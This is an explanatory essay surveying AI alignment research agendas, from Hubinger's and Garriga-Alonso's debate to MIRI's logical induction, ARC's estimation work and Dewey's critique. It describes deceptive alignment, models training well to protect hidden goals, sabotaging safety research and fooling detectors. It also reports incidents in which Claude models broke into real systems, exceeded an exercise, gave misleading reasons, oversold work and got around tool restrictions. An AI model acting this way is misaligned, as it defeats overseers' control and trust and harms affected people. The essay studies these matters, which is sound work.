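Researchers can learn little from these agents about the limits of their successors. In an interview for Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow down. If he is right, researchers may not be able to repeat their studies many more times.

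### Whether good behaviour now is evidence about later systems

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argues that this doesn't show the problem is solved, because developers haven't met the hard versions of it yet. People can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, but they won't be able to once its work becomes too complex for them to understand.

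He also worries that a model could behave well for the wrong reasons. He considers three ways training might cause this, and in early 2024 he estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic.

| Source of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | Hubinger's view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 5–10% | Now 1–5% |
| Later training that selects a misaligned persona | 10–15% | Only easily detected cases so far |
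| Extensive training on long real-world tasks | 20–25% | Not yet meaningfully encountered |

A persona is a character that a model has learned to play. Hubinger thinks many of today's misaligned personas resemble AIs from fiction, which makes them easy to spot. A more capable model might instead act as it predicts a real superintelligence would, and a misaligned persona of that kind could hide much better.

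He is most worried about long tasks. If developers train a model to run a business for profit, they reward it for gathering resources and influence. Enough of this training could produce an agent with long-term goals of its own. Such an agent would have a reason to behave well during training so that developers didn't change those goals, and training based only on results would then have nothing to correct.

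Garriga-Alonso takes the opposite view in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* He argues that models have become better at doing what developers intend as developers have put them under increasing optimisation pressure. He cites an experiment in which a model playing a stock trader used inside information, but the misbehaviour almost disappeared when its instructions strongly discouraged it. He adds that models are bad at hiding schemes in their written reasoning, and that nobody had seen one scheming to take over the world. He sees no reason why such thoughts should suddenly appear later, and expects each aligned model to help align the next.

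David Dalrymple ("davidad"), whose list of problems Arb Research used, has also become more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

Bayes' rule helps to locate the disagreement. Let $E$ be the observation that current models behave well, and let "easy" and "hard" describe the problem of aligning superintelligence:

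$$\frac{P(\text{easy}\mid E)}{P(\text{hard}\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid\text{easy})}{P(E\mid\text{hard})}\times\frac{P(\text{easy})}{P(\text{hard})}$$

Hubinger's argument implies that the middle ratio is close to 1, because today's models would probably behave well even if alignment is hard. Garriga-Alonso thinks the ratio is much larger, because the theories that make alignment look hard led him to expect ruthless optimisers by now. It is hard to say who is right because, as Decker notes, the early theorists had a different kind of AI in mind.

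The two also disagree about how much more capable each model will be than the last. Hubinger replied to Garriga-Alonso that capabilities grow exponentially, so the gap between each model and the one supervising it will widen. Another researcher answered that this depends on the units. The length of task that models can complete has grown exponentially, but its logarithm has grown linearly, and so have some combined benchmark scores. None of these measures shows whether one model can reliably catch the faults of the next, which Garriga-Alonso's plan requires.

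Garriga-Alonso expects that no single new model will be powerful enough to take over, so developers will learn from misaligned models as engineers learn from a collapsed bridge. Hubinger agrees that a sudden takeover is unlikely, but thinks a misaligned model could sabotage safety research and pass its goals on to a successor it helps to design. Unlike a bridge collapse, this kind of failure might go unnoticed until it is too late.

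The 2026 incidents don't fully fit either researcher's view. When researchers added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often, as Garriga-Alonso would predict, but Mythos 5 was far less responsive to signs of real harm. Hubinger had written that misaligned models put their bad reasoning in plain view, but Mythos 5's stated reasons were misleading. Still, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to evade oversight, so the incidents weren't examples of the power-seeking Hubinger fears most.

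Some researchers dispute that current models are well aligned. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, models often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger or harder tasks. If so, the models' good record comes largely from tasks that are easiest to check.

Even an excellent record might not cover the cases that matter. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls situations in which an AI system could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". Developers can't safely test how the system would behave in them. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (2026), Rohan Subramani is about 90% confident that current models do roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If they do, he thinks there is an 80% chance that this will stay true through early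 superintelligences. He still puts the existential risk from misalignment above 10%, because of the rare inputs on which models misbehave.

Garriga-Alonso thinks theory is still necessary. In his research profile, *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, he calls alignment basically solved for current models but says researchers still have to forecast what future systems will look like and solve their problems before they come up.

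## How a research agenda turns a distant worry into a question

Researchers who want to solve a future system's problems early need a version of those problems that they can work on today. Theorists usually find one by naming a worry, removing details until only the confusing part remains in a simple setting, stating the conditions a solution would have to satisfy, and then trying to prove or refute a claim.

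Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014) reduced the worry that a superintelligence would resist people who try to correct it to a problem about an agent and an off button. A solution is a set of preferences that make the agent shut down when someone presses the button, but give it no reason to press the button itself or to stop anyone else from pressing it. These requirements rule out the simplest answers. An agent that prefers carrying on to shutting down has a reason to guard the button, and one that prefers shutting down has a reason to press it. Stuart Armstrong proposed making the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the button, which Soares and Fallenstein considered only a partial solution.

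The button problem leaves out almost everything about a real system. Someone could solve it and still show little about superintelligence, unless they also had an argument that the simple setting keeps the difficult part of the real problem.

### MIRI's technical agenda

Soares and Fallenstein's research plan for MIRI began with three challenges. Developers would have to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, make it tolerate human error and cooperate with people who correct it, and specify goals that are actually good. The off button is part of the second challenge.

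They then chose problems using four criteria. A problem had to be tractable now. It had to have few other people working on it, which ruled out program verification because that already had an active research community. It had to help with alignment in particular, not just with building intelligent systems. And it had to be something people couldn't safely leave to AI, since they shouldn't ask a system that has reasons to deceive them to work out how to remove those reasons.

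Soares and Fallenstein raised the most questions about how to make agents reliable. They thought that justified confidence in a system requires knowing exactly what problem it is meant to solve and why its design solves it. No one can explain a design that doesn't exist yet, but researchers can start defining the problem. Mathematicians had already developed partial definitions of reasoning and deciding, such as probability theory, so researchers could look for where these fail. They had no such starting point for human intentions, which Soares and Fallenstein called vague and dependent on context. Some of the pair's questions about learning values also required a better theory of how an agent models the world.

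Their work on this challenge, highly reliable agent design (HRAD), had four topics:

- **Realistic world-models.** Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction places the predictor outside the world it predicts. Researchers need a version for an agent that is part of the world.
- **Decision theory.** An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If it treats the copy's choice as fixed, it will betray the copy, even though the two must choose alike and would both do better by cooperating.
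- **Logical uncertainty.** An agent often knows all the relevant facts but hasn't had time to work out what follows from them.
- **Vingean reflection.** An agent has to decide whether to trust a smarter successor whose actions it can't predict. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that relies on one can't easily vouch for a successor that reasons the same way.

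Soares and Fallenstein compared the theory they wanted with the theory of computer chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches all possible continuations. No computer could run it, but engineers could use it to understand what their practical programs were approximating.

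MIRI's questions come from its decision to study what any advanced reasoner would have to do, whatever its design. If the dangers of real systems come mostly from how training shapes them, the answers could be correct but of little use. The agenda also may not meet its own criteria, since a theory of good reasoning might help people build intelligent systems of any kind. Soares and Fallenstein conceded this but thought the theory would help with aligned systems in particular. They also accepted that their early work might prove irrelevant, but thought making no preparations was a much larger risk.

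### From logical uncertainty to logical induction

The best worked-out result from this agenda concerns logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein introduced the problem with the example of a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone might be unsure where the ball will come out because they don't know which machine is in the box. They could also know every part of the machine and still be unsure because they haven't traced what it does. A superintelligence would constantly face this second kind of uncertainty, since working out the consequences of a plan takes time.

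**Why ordinary probability fails.** Probability theory requires that if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ is at least as probable as $A$. Let $\phi$ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If $\phi$ is true, then it follows from anything at all, including $1+1=2$. This gives

$$\Pr(\phi)\;\ge\;\Pr(1+1=2)\;=\;1$$

A perfect probabilistic reasoner would therefore have to be certain of $\phi$ before computing a single digit. People have known about this problem since at least 1950. Many proposed suspending the rule until someone proves the implication, but that leaves the probability unspecified until then.

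*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) lists 17 properties that people had wanted from a good reasoner. For example, a reasoner with no efficient way to predict the digits of π should give about a 10% chance that a distant digit is a 7. Some of the properties conflict. No computable method can both have consistent beliefs in the limit and become certain of every true general statement as it checks more cases. Garrabrant and colleagues built their method to satisfy just two of the properties: it is computable, and nobody can exploit it in practice. They then proved that ten others follow.

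"Logical Induction" treats each sentence as a share that pays \$1 if the sentence is true. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will both buy and sell. Each day, a slow theorem prover adds to its list of proved sentences, the reasoner posts new prices, and traders place orders. A trader is any rule that turns the history of prices into orders, and it is efficient if the time it takes to produce its strategy for day $n$ grows no faster than a polynomial in $n$.

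"Logical Induction," by Garrabrant and colleagues, adapts an older argument for ordinary probability, under which beliefs are irrational if a bookmaker could design a set of bets that is sure to lose the believer money. By that standard, a bookmaker who has computed one more digit of π than the reasoner can show that the reasoner is irrational. The paper requires only that no *efficient* trader can win without limit.

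**What exploitation means.** Suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share every day, and the prover reaches the sentence on day 10. Before then, nothing proved so far guarantees that the shares will pay out, so the trader could be down by as much as \$4.50. From day 10 each share is certainly worth \$1, and by day 1,000 the trader is up by \$500. The losses have a limit and the gains don't. In general, a trader exploits the market if the set

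$$\Big\{\,\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ \mathbb{W}\ \text{consistent with}\ D_n\Big\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. Here $T_i$ is the trade made on day $i$, including the cash paid or received, and $D_n$ is the list of sentences proved by day $n$. $\mathbb{W}$ is any way of labelling sentences true or false that doesn't visibly contradict that list, and it fixes what the trader's holdings are worth. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

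Traders don't need to know which sentences are true. If a sentence and its negation each cost 40 cents, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and be sure of getting \$1.

A sentence about its own price could break the market. An example is "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and everyone should buy. Otherwise, it is false and everyone should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues solved this by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so between a price at which the trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither.

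Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for any theorem prover, there is a computable logical inductor. They combined all efficient traders into one firm, limiting each trader's budget and giving later traders less and less weight. Each day, their algorithm searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most a tiny amount. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so these prices keep every trader from exploiting it.

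Many guarantees follow from the same kind of argument. Suppose a price kept swinging between below 40 cents and above 60 cents. A trader could buy one share whenever the price was low and sell it when the price was high, making at least 20 cents each time without holding more than one share. No trader can do this forever, so every price must settle. In the limit, provable sentences cost \$1, refutable ones cost nothing, and sentences that the theory can neither prove nor refute cost strictly between the two. These final prices obey the rules of probability.

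An inductor also learns patterns faster than the prover can confirm them. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though no single proof covers every input. Proving that it does so for a particular input may require running the program, which could take years. But these claims are quick to write down, and the theorem guarantees that the inductor's price for the $n$th claim on day $n$ approaches \$1, however long the proofs take.

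The theorem sets no limit on how long any of this takes, and no algorithm can compute one in general. If an algorithm could give a date by which the price of each provable sentence would be close to \$1, people could use it to decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is known to be impossible. The inductor also runs extremely slowly and can't focus its computation on a particular question. It is unclear how well it handles questions about what would follow if something impossible were true. Decision theory seems to need answers to such questions, because an agent that follows a fixed program has to consider actions it will never take.

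In a shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) added that the way their inductor updates its beliefs is not very transparent. They never meant the inductor for practical use, but hoped that AI researchers could one day justify practical methods by relating them to an ideal that provably behaves well. *Learning Theory*, a list of open questions from the UK's AI Security Institute, asks for guarantees for agents that could run on the hardware of leading AI developers, so that proofs apply to real systems rather than to idealised predictors. Logical induction doesn't meet that standard. It is a good answer to the question about reasoning, but nobody has yet connected it to the safety of a system that someone might build.

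### Starting from today's machine learning

Other researchers wanted questions they could test from the start. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues argued that talk of superintelligence could become needlessly speculative and imprecise. They looked instead for general ways machine learning systems cause accidents, and illustrated five with an imaginary cleaning robot.

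| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone because it can't keep asking what is rubbish |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Use habits learned in an office on a factory floor |

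Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments for each problem, but their treatment of side effects looks a lot like MIRI's method. A designer can't list everything a robot shouldn't disturb, such as a vase, so the robot needs a general reason to leave things alone. The designer could penalise any difference from how the room looked at the start, but then the robot would try to stop people from changing anything. It would be better to compare the room with how it would look if the robot did nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box is dangerous.

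Another idea is to penalise the robot's influence, measured by how precisely its actions can control its future surroundings. By this measure, a button that cuts power to a million homes gives the robot just one bit of influence, because the robot can either press it or not. The penalty might also lead the robot to break the vase now so that it can't break it later.

MIRI had raised the same problem under the name "domesticity", pointing out that even an agent's own memory is part of the physical world it is supposed to leave alone. The two groups reached this problem from very different starting points, which is some evidence that it doesn't depend on either group's assumptions.

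Amodei and colleagues base their questions on current methods because they expect the same basic problems to matter more as systems improve. If superintelligent systems fail in ways that weaker ones show no sign of, researchers could gather excellent evidence about the wrong failures. Their work would still make existing systems safer, which MIRI could not promise of its own research.

Even for existing systems, a neat definition can miss part of the problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the definitions to real cases to find aspects of the risk that the usual frameworks don't cover.

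A recent funding agenda, Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), can start from failures that deployed models already show, such as flattering users, deceiving them and gaming objectives. It also includes basic conceptual questions, such as when it helps to describe a model as having a "goal". It treats oversight of superhuman systems as a problem that was mostly theoretical until recently but that researchers can now study with experiments. Its hardest question is what evidence would justify relying on a test outside the settings in which people have tried it. Using experiments on current models to prepare for superintelligence depends on a good answer, because nobody has tried these tests on a superintelligent system.

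### Searching for the worst case

Paul Christiano, who also worked on *Concrete Problems*, leads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory. In *My research methodology*, he describes a method that doesn't require knowing what future AI will be like. He proposes a way of training AI, then looks for any plausible story in which it produces a model that deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he rejects or repairs the proposal, even if the story is unlikely.

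In the simplest of his three examples, an AI predicts videos of what its plans would lead to, and people rate the videos. But a model that understands the world better than the raters might find a plan that hacks the cameras to show them pleasant but false footage. Even if the raters used AI assistants to spot such plans, the model might still rely on knowledge about off-screen events that is too complex to divide into pieces the assistants can check.

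Christiano considered searching only for world models that people can understand. He imagined this failing with an AI that simulates the world atom by atom and never represents the things people care about. He then noticed that this story was impossible, since a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But the same problem arose in a more realistic story, in which the AI's concepts are alien to people.

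The method is fast because researchers can reject most ideas without building anything. The Alignment Research Center concedes that the method may miss strategies that work by exploiting the structure of realistic models. Christiano guessed that he had a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story. If the search failed, he hoped to learn which simple cases make alignment hard.

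*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* argues that this approach is closer to MIRI's than it looks. MIRI uses "deconfusion" for work that makes a muddled question clear enough to reason about. A contest between proposals and counterexamples can also do this if both sides start informally and become more precise.

ARC's current question is much narrower. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* begins with a plan to build a detector $C$ that estimates how likely an output is to be catastrophic, and to train a model $M$ to keep its average reading low:

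$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\,C(M(x))\,]$$

A smarter model might fool the detector. Even with a perfect detector, the average would be hard to estimate by random sampling. If one input in a billion leads to catastrophe, a million random inputs have a 99.9% chance of missing it. ARC therefore wants to estimate the average from the model's weights, without running the model. According to its *ARC progress update*, ARC reorganised its work in 2025 around estimating the average better than random sampling does, because that goal was more concrete than its earlier ones.

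The simplest test case is a network with random weights that has learned nothing. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, reports success on this case for a basic type of network called a multilayer perceptron. Estimating its average output to within an error of about $\varepsilon$ by sampling takes roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs. For a network of width $n$ and fixed depth, each run takes about $n^2$ steps. ARC's algorithm is faster by a factor of $n$ when the permitted error is small enough:

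$$\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{for sampling, compared with}\quad\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{for ARC's algorithm}$$

The method starts by approximating the activity inside the network with bell curves, then tracks the most important deviations from them through each layer. On networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although it often took longer to run because ARC had not optimised it for the hardware. It did even better on rare events. With about as much computation as $N$ samples require, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30%, where sampling is almost useless.

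Training makes other deviations important, and ARC doesn't yet know how to find which ones to track. It compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The next step is to update the estimate as training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder. The belief behind the programme is much broader than the result. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the accompanying paper, cites a conjecture that some method of this kind can match or beat any way of estimating a computation's output.

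In *returning to arc*, Christiano explains that the plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding explanations for what a neural network does is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less likely than not. If the second assumption is false, the results on random networks will still be correct mathematics but won't help anyone detect a deceptive model. If existing alignment methods hold up, ARC's work may turn out to have been unnecessary. Christiano puts the chance that those methods break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20–30%, and the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

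He also expects that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance the Alignment Research Center (ARC) will know within 6 to 12 months. Few theoretical agendas come with a timeline that critics can check. Narrowing the question has also made the work easier to divide among researchers. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes handing different kinds of computation to different academics. Soares couldn't find this sort of division of labour among the leaders of alignment agendas.

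### Definitions with guarantees

The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to do so. Goldwasser won the Turing Award and co-invented zero-knowledge proofs. The institute takes modern cryptography as its model. Codemakers used to invent ciphers, wait for someone to break them and patch the holes. Cryptographers escaped this cycle by defining security precisely and designing systems that meet the definition under stated mathematical assumptions.

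One standard definition of secure encryption shows what this involves. An attacker chooses two messages and receives an encrypted copy of one. The encryption is secure if no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than chance at guessing which message was encrypted. The definition covers attacks that nobody has thought of, because it limits the attacker's computing power but not their methods. The logical induction criterion has the same form, with efficient traders in place of efficient attackers.

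RESI calls for similar definitions for AI safety. Its researchers would state a safety objective and their assumptions, then either design a mechanism that meets the objective or prove that no mechanism can. An impossibility proof would count as progress because it would show that the objective or the assumptions must change. They would also study whether guarantees survive when developers combine models, tools and people into larger systems, since combining safe parts can produce an unsafe system. RESI argues that researchers can study the constraints any superintelligence would have to satisfy, in answer to the objection that nobody can study such a system before it exists. Examining existing systems also has limits, since cryptographers did not get far by examining the ciphers of their day.

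The institute was still choosing its topics when it described these plans, so its case rests on what its founders and others achieved in cryptography. It treats safety as something people can define in advance, and this choice determines its questions. In encryption, the designer knows what the attacker wants and which information to protect, but a definition of safe behaviour might have to cover harms that people recognise only when they see them. If the definition omits one, a system could meet it and still cause that harm, and proof that the system meets the definition might make its developers less likely to look for the harm.

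## The argument that basic theory protects against unforeseen failures

Some researchers expect basic theory to help even with failures nobody has thought to define, because people who understand how a system reasons should make fewer mistakes of every kind. The clearest statement of this argument comes from a sceptic, Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. In 2017, he tried to set out the case for MIRI's research on highly reliable agent design (HRAD).

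### Dewey's five steps

Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed versions of the case. None of them seemed to capture MIRI's views well, so he fell back on a simple one:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and many plausible systems will at some point become too capable for people to intervene.
2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, developers don't know what they are doing and will probably make many mistakes in its design.
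3. Even minor mistakes are likely to make the system catastrophically misaligned.
4. Developers who lack such a description will therefore probably cause a catastrophe. To avoid one, they need to understand deeply what they are building, starting with that description.
5. None of this depends on a particular failure, or on a link between a failure and one of HRAD's topics. Fundamental understanding is valuable because it helps people avoid "unknown unknown" problems.

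The fifth step makes the argument hard to attack or confirm. The argument never relied on a known danger, so critics can't object that decision theory doesn't address one. But supporters also can't point to a specific failure that the theory would prevent.

Dewey agreed that some systems would pass a point of no return, that some plausible mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried if nobody can describe what an advanced system is doing. But he doubted that HRAD would provide that description, and gave it about a 10% chance of being very helpful.

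The argument has a gap at step four, because developers could need deep understanding but not this kind. Dewey saw HRAD as one form of basic science, which has an outstanding record of discoveries that would have been hard to predict, such as Maxwell's and Turing's. It can also give engineers a language for stating guarantees and help them design better tests. But people remember the confusions that led to great discoveries better than those that led nowhere, so the record probably makes basic science look more successful than it has been.

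### Soares's correction

Soares replied in the comments that the summary was decent, but he changed two of the steps. He replaced step three with the claim that developers can make many seemingly small mistakes early that leave the finished system extremely hard to align.

He compared these to a choice the designers of the C programming language made in the early 1970s. A program needs a way to find where a piece of text ends. It can store the length in front of the text or put a zero character at the end, and C's designers chose the zero. Without a stored length, a program can't determine how much room a copy needs until it finds the zero. If the text is too long, the copy can overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and attackers have exploited this for decades.

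The example shows how one early choice can cause many later failures that nobody foresaw individually. It is weaker evidence for the value of theory, because programmers already knew about storing the length. C's designers mainly lacked a reason to think the choice would matter so much.

Soares didn't expect most serious flaws to end in catastrophe. If a safety-conscious team failed, he thought the most likely reasons were that it couldn't build advanced AI at all, or that it could easily see its system was misaligned but couldn't fix it in a reasonable time. In the second case, the failure is no surprise, but the team needs theory that it no longer has time to develop.

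Soares also gave unknown unknowns less weight than Dewey had. MIRI often focused on failures it thought were easy to foresee. For example, a goal might match the intended one in a weak system but diverge from it in a stronger one, or a system might have reasons to mislead its programmers.

This puzzled Dewey, because Soares's example of a research problem, logical uncertainty, wasn't tied to any particular failure. Soares answered that open problems and failures rarely match one to one. If researchers understood how a system reasons about consequences it hasn't worked out yet, he said, they could deal more easily with many known failures at once and, "plausibly, unknown ones". He added that MIRI would have chosen different problems if it had expected a very different set of failures. So the argument depends on predictions about how AI will go wrong, which critics can dispute.

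### Four cases for the same research

Defenders of work on highly reliable agent designs (HRAD) differ in what they expect from it. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) distinguishes four cases for it, drawing on published work, forum discussions and conversations with experts.

| Case | What the research would provide | A main objection |
|---|---|---|
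| Incidental utility | Some insight that is useful for safety | It might advance AI capabilities more than safety |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, with or without an exact theory | Other research also clarifies concepts |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one advanced system that people understand | Good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any advanced system will do | The same, with many more systems to cover |

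Incidental utility is the easiest case to defend, but it doesn't help a funder choose between agendas. The other three cases include the much stronger claim that nobody can align smarter-than-human AI without this research. Even the incidental utility case has critics. Wei Dai, who once worked on decision theory, cited the risk of advancing capabilities as one reason he stopped.

Precise specification and prediction differ in their logic. Let $P_T(x)$ mean that theory $T$ allows people to understand and predict, well enough to be satisfied, how the advanced AI system $x$ will act. The two cases then claim

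$$\exists T\,\exists x\;P_T(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\exists T\,\forall x\;P_T(x)$$

The first formula means that some theory works for at least one system, and the second that some theory works for every system. The first can be true even if nobody understands any system in use. Such a theory protects people only if developers build the system it covers, and they might not if an opaque neural network is cheaper or more capable. A commenter on Dewey's post reported that MIRI seemed hopeful that fundamental insights would produce AI that is simply better, but the commenter expected safe designs to continue to perform much worse than the alternatives.

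The second claim would cover systems built by any method, but it looks too strong. In the 1950s, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether what the program computes has a given non-trivial property. His proof rules out exact answers about all programs, but not rough predictions about the kinds of system people are likely to build. John Wentworth, who explicitly works towards prediction, has a theory of the rougher kind in mind and compares it to statistical mechanics. Physicists could in principle calculate everything about a gas from quantum mechanics, but in practice they can't predict much of interest without the statistical theory. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who made the case for prediction, although some critics seem to have argued against it.

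Deconfusion is the goal that requires the least of the theory. Abram Demski, for example, works on agent foundations because he thinks safety work is fairly hopeless while people remain so confused about what they are studying. He doesn't believe there is one true theory of rationality to find. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objects that agent foundations is too far removed from real systems. Insights about ideal reasoning would have to improve people's understanding of machine learning, which would then have to help them with advanced AI. He thinks only a precise theory could still be useful after both steps, and doubts that MIRI will find one. He makes an exception for deconfusion that is directly about AI safety, such as explaining what is wrong with the claim that people could just unplug a dangerous system.

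### A calculation with invented numbers

The case for theory also depends on how much of the danger is unforeseen. Suppose a future system could fail in five known ways, each with a probability of 2%, and in ways nobody has thought of with a combined probability of 20%. These numbers are invented. If all the risks are independent, the chance that nothing goes wrong is

$$0.98^5\times0.80\approx72.3\%$$

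An engineer who eliminates one known failure raises the chance of safety to $0.98^4\times0.80\approx73.8\%$. A theorist whose work cuts every risk by a tenth, including the risk of unforeseen failures, solves no problem completely but raises it slightly more, to $0.982^5\times0.82\approx74.9\%$. Even if engineers eliminated all five known failures, the chance of safety would only reach 80%.

The comparison changes with the size of the unforeseen risk and with whether theory reduces it:

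| Unforeseen risk | No further work | One known failure eliminated | Every risk cut by a tenth | Only known risks cut by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85.9% | 87.6% | 87.2% | 86.8% |
| 20% | 72.3% | 73.8% | 74.9% | 73.1% |
| 50% | 45.2% | 46.1% | 50.2% | 45.7% |

With these numbers, cutting every risk by a tenth is better than eliminating one known failure only if the unforeseen risk is above about 9%. If theory has no effect on the unforeseen risk, the engineer always does better. But even a small effect can be enough. When the unforeseen risk is 20%, a theory that cuts known risks by a tenth does as well as the engineer if it also cuts the unforeseen risk by 4%.

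Nobody knows how large the unforeseen risk is, and it is even harder to tell whether a piece of theory has reduced it. Someone who already believes in the theory can therefore choose numbers that justify it. The example also assumes that the engineer's work and the theorist's cost the same.

The assumption that failures are independent is also questionable, and this one favours the engineer. MIRI expects many failures to share a cause, namely that developers don't understand how their system reasons. In the extreme case, the five known failures would always occur together. The chance of safety would then start at $0.98\times0.80=78.4\%$, and eliminating one of the five would not change it, because the other four would still occur. Cutting every risk by a tenth would raise it to about 80.5%.

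### The record of complete theories

One way to find out whether theory reduces risks is to look at what earlier theories have done. Dewey looked for cases in which people had used a complete mathematical description of an AI system to explain or fix its problems, or to design a system that avoided them, but he found none.

His main example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and favours simple ones, giving a hypothesis written as a program of $\ell$ bits a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told Dewey that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but MIRI was claiming much more for its own theories.

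He suggested several reasons for the lack of examples. Even an approximation of the ideal might require more resources than a practical system has, or it might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. People might also describe a neural network as an approximation of ideal prediction without learning anything about how it could fail. Dewey allowed that perhaps nobody had tried hard enough. He wrote that trying to apply such theories to real systems would be very informative and was the most likely way for him to become more optimistic. Logical induction, published the year before, hasn't yet provided such an example.

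Soares replied that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field was already using, such as searching through possible moves and penalising complexity. He preferred to compare HRAD with the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. Machine learning researchers use Bayesian arguments to justify their methods, and he expected a good model of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way. This is a good reason to think theory can help, but Bayes's rule describes only one part of good reasoning, so its success doesn't show that people need a complete account of it.

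A commenter suggested a comparison that fits this narrower claim. Programmers find it surprisingly hard to write software in which several processes share the same data. The processes may change it in the wrong order or wait for one another forever. Temporal logic lets programmers state exactly what they want, for instance that whenever a process requests access, it eventually gets it:

$$\Box\,(\text{request}\rightarrow\Diamond\,\text{access})$$

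Here $\Box$ means "always" and $\Diamond$ means "eventually". A programmer can check whether a model of the software follows this rule for every possible sequence of events, including those nobody would have thought to test. The rule doesn't cover other problems, such as excessive memory use.

Like a definition of secure encryption, this kind of theory protects against unforeseen ways a known kind of failure could happen, but not against kinds of failure that nobody has described.

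### Whether early failures give enough warning

In his other objection, Dewey accepted that poor understanding may leave many unforeseen failures, but he expected some of them to appear in early systems, before the stakes were extremely high. Researchers who were thinking about advanced AI would notice them and work out what theory was missing.

He didn't think this was guaranteed. Some failures give no early sign. In what Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", for example, a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop cooperating. Other failures might give a warning that comes too late or is hard to connect with a gap in theory. And if Soares is right that this kind of understanding is especially hard to improvise late in development, even a clear warning might not help.

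There were early signs of some of the failures seen in 2026. In September, Anthropic concluded that the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems were not a new kind of misalignment. The company had already reported milder forms of the same faults. For example, Claude Fable 5 had made excuses for price-fixing in a business exercise after describing the practice as unethical. But researchers hadn't seen how severe these faults could become.

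People were slow to notice some failures. One break-in happened in January, and Anthropic found it only after publishing its account of the other three at the end of July. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the model had internet access. The company later searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Other failures were easy to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, ten independent runs would have about a 90% chance of revealing the problem.

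Many of the failures also did little damage, as Dewey's argument requires. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around restrictions on data or on its own tools. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

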